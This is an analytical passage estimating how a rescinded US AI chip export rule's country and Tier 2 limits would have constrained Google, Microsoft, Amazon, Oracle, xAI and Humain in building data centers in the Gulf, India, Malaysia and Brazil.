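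Chip licensing also affected the pace of these projects. Microsoft did not get a license to ship GB300s to the Emirates until September 2025. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that in July 2026 Commerce removed the license requirement for the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, Amazon and xAI. The Emirates is therefore a partial exception to the rule that chip exports to the Gulf generally need a license.

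### Humain's American customers

If Humain owns the chips and an American company rents them, the American company's percentages do not change. Humain evidently intends to own at least some of the chips, since it has arranged a loan of up to $293 million to buy chips for about 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). As an NVEU, Humain would have been allowed enough chips for the whole 84 megawatts, or about 103,000 H100 equivalents if they were all GB300s.

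The unnamed American customer's 50 megawatts would support 43,000 to 61,000 chips. If the customer owned them, it would have needed about 610,000 to 870,000 chips in total to stay within the limit. All five of the largest American owners had that many at the end of 2025, but a smaller company would have had to rent from Humain.

xAI would have faced the same choice on a larger scale. In November 2025, it and Humain announced a 500-megawatt data center in Saudi Arabia. Filling it would take 430,000 to 610,000 H100 equivalents, and xAI could have owned them all only with a fleet of at least 6 million.

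Amazon's Saudi region would have fit more easily within the limits. Half of its $5.3 billion would buy 106,000 H100 equivalents, or 4.4 percent of Amazon's enlarged fleet.

### Google in Visakhapatnam

Google's site in India is the clearest case of a single American company that would have had to wait. A gigawatt there would hold 860,000 to 1.22 million H100 equivalents. Google had 4.98 million at the end of 2025, so adding the whole site would have put 15 to 20 percent of its total in India. To keep the site within the 7 percent limit, Google would have needed a total of 12 to 17 million.

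Power is a better guide to the site's size than Google's budget. At $25,000 each, half of the $15 billion would buy only 300,000 H100 equivalents, which suggests a smaller site, but Google pays much less for its own chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025, when its stock of them grew by about 3 million H100 equivalents. That is roughly $4,000 per H100 equivalent, excluding servers and buildings.

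Google would not have filled a gigawatt in a day, however, and its plan runs to 2030. The table shows how much of the site it could have filled if its fleet merely doubled each year, which is slower than the world's total has been growing:

| End of year | Google's fleet | 7 percent limit | Power that limit would fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.98 million | 349,000 | 290–410 MW |
| 2026 | 9.96 million | 697,000 | 570–810 MW |
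| 2027 | 19.9 million | 1,394,000 | 1,140–1,620 MW |

On these figures, Google could have filled a gigawatt during 2027. Newer chips will do more work per megawatt, so they would have used up the limit faster. If they did twice as much, the site would hold 1.7 to 2.4 million H100 equivalents, and Google would have reached a limit of that size by the end of 2028. Doubling is probably cautious. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone equaled two-fifths of Google's whole fleet at the end of 2025, though some of those chips went to Anthropic.

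If an Indian partner had owned the chips, Google would have kept its allowance for other sites, but this site would have been smaller. As an NVEU, AdaniConneX could have owned up to 320,000 H100 equivalents in 2027, enough for 260 to 370 megawatts. If Airtel had also become an NVEU, the two could have filled at most about three-quarters of the gigawatt. Google could have filled the site fastest by splitting ownership of the chips with its partners, provided BIS approved them.

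Microsoft's plan for India would have fit more easily within the limits. Half of the $17.5 billion investment would buy 350,000 H100 equivalents, and Microsoft would have needed a total fleet of 5 million to stay within the 7 percent limit for a single country. It had about 70 percent of that fleet at the end of 2025 and four years to spend the money.

### Malaysia, Brazil and the total outside Tier 1

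With half its budget, Oracle could have bought 130,000 H100s for Malaysia. Counting the new chips as part of its fleet, they would have made up 30 percent of the total at the start of 2025, 11.5 percent at the end of the year, and 6.5 percent of a fleet of 2 million. None of the Brazilian budgets would have put a company over the limits. Microsoft's would buy about 54,000 H100 equivalents and Amazon's 36,000 over ten years.

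The next table is a deliberately harsh test. It assumes that each company installs everything at once, and that Oracle owns all of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. The last column includes the projects discussed above in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Malaysia and Brazil:

| Company | Largest project | Share in that country, end-2025 fleet plus the project | Share in that country, fleet twice the end-2025 size | All Tier 2 projects, end-2025 fleet plus the projects |
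|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | India | 15–20% | 9–12% | 15–20% |
| Microsoft | India | 9% | 5% | 16–17% |
| Amazon | India | 10% | 6% | 18% |
| Oracle | Emirates | 15–20% | 9–12% | 23–27% |

Every company would have exceeded 7 percent in at least one country if it had built all its projects at once, but only Oracle might have exceeded 25 percent in total. The last column leaves out chips the companies already had in other Tier 2 countries, such as Singapore and Israel, so the true totals would be higher. Google or Microsoft would need a great many such chips to reach 25 percent, especially if its fleet had doubled. The results fit Patel and colleagues' forecast that the country limit would be the first to matter.

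### Building at home over the same period

The 50 percent minimum would probably not have affected any of these companies. SiliconANGLE's *Cloud earnings bring capex clarity, concern and confusion* (2026) puts the combined capital spending of Meta, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Amazon at more than $615 billion in 2026. Their Indian and Gulf budgets above come to about $22 billion a year, less than 4 percent of that total, even counting all of Amazon's Indian businesses and the whole Saudi region in a single year. Malaysia and Brazil would add less than one percentage point.

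These figures do not show how much the companies spent in Tier 1 allies, which would also have counted against the 50 percent limit. A company could have reached that limit by building heavily in Norway, Japan and the United Kingdom. But most of the largest sites are in the United States. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100 equivalents at one site by the end of 2028, all owned by Oracle. Oracle would have needed more than that abroad for its US share to fall below half, and the entire Stargate UAE cluster would hold at most about 1.2 million.

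OpenAI's plans are similarly lopsided. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a lease from an American developer for ten times the power of Stargate UAE.

### Other reasons for building where they did

The end of the rule does not explain all of this foreign building. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the Abu Dhabi campus on 15 May 2025, two days after the department abandoned the rule, so the parties must have planned it while the rule was still due to take effect. They also had a diplomatic bargain in which, according to The Straits Times, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for advanced chips. The end of the rule probably affected the size of the campus more than the decision to build it, because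 a gigawatt would have been very hard to fit under anyone's limit.

Electricity is part of the Gulf's appeal for data centers, but it also limits how fast they can grow there. The full Emirati campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. In Saudi Arabia, the problem is connecting new sites. Humain's latest loans include $373 million for grid connections for up to a gigawatt, more than the $293 million for chips. Humain could also struggle to find tenants, according to Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*. A company short of customers or grid connections would have built slowly with or without the rule's percentage limits.

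Data laws and local demand matter more for ordinary cloud regions. Amazon's Saudi region is partly a response to rules on keeping data in the country, as ServerNews notes, and India's central bank has required companies to store payment data in India since 2018. Such rules give a cloud company a reason to keep some servers in the country whatever the export policy. But Indian payments need far less than a gigawatt of capacity, and Google's reasons to build at that scale were cheap land, state incentives, and a very large market. India's federal tax exemption for foreign cloud companies came in February 2026, too late to have caused Google's or Microsoft's announcement, though it may encourage them to carry out their plans.

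Since February 2026, however, the war with Iran has given the Emirates a reason to spread out its data centers. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. Emirati officials now expect to spread the rest of the campus over several sites and may put some of it underground. The 7 percent limit would also have protected companies against this kind of loss by capping the share of their computing power in any one country, although BIS did not give that as a reason for the limit. Amazon probably had far less than 7 percent of its computing power in the Emirates at the time of the attacks.
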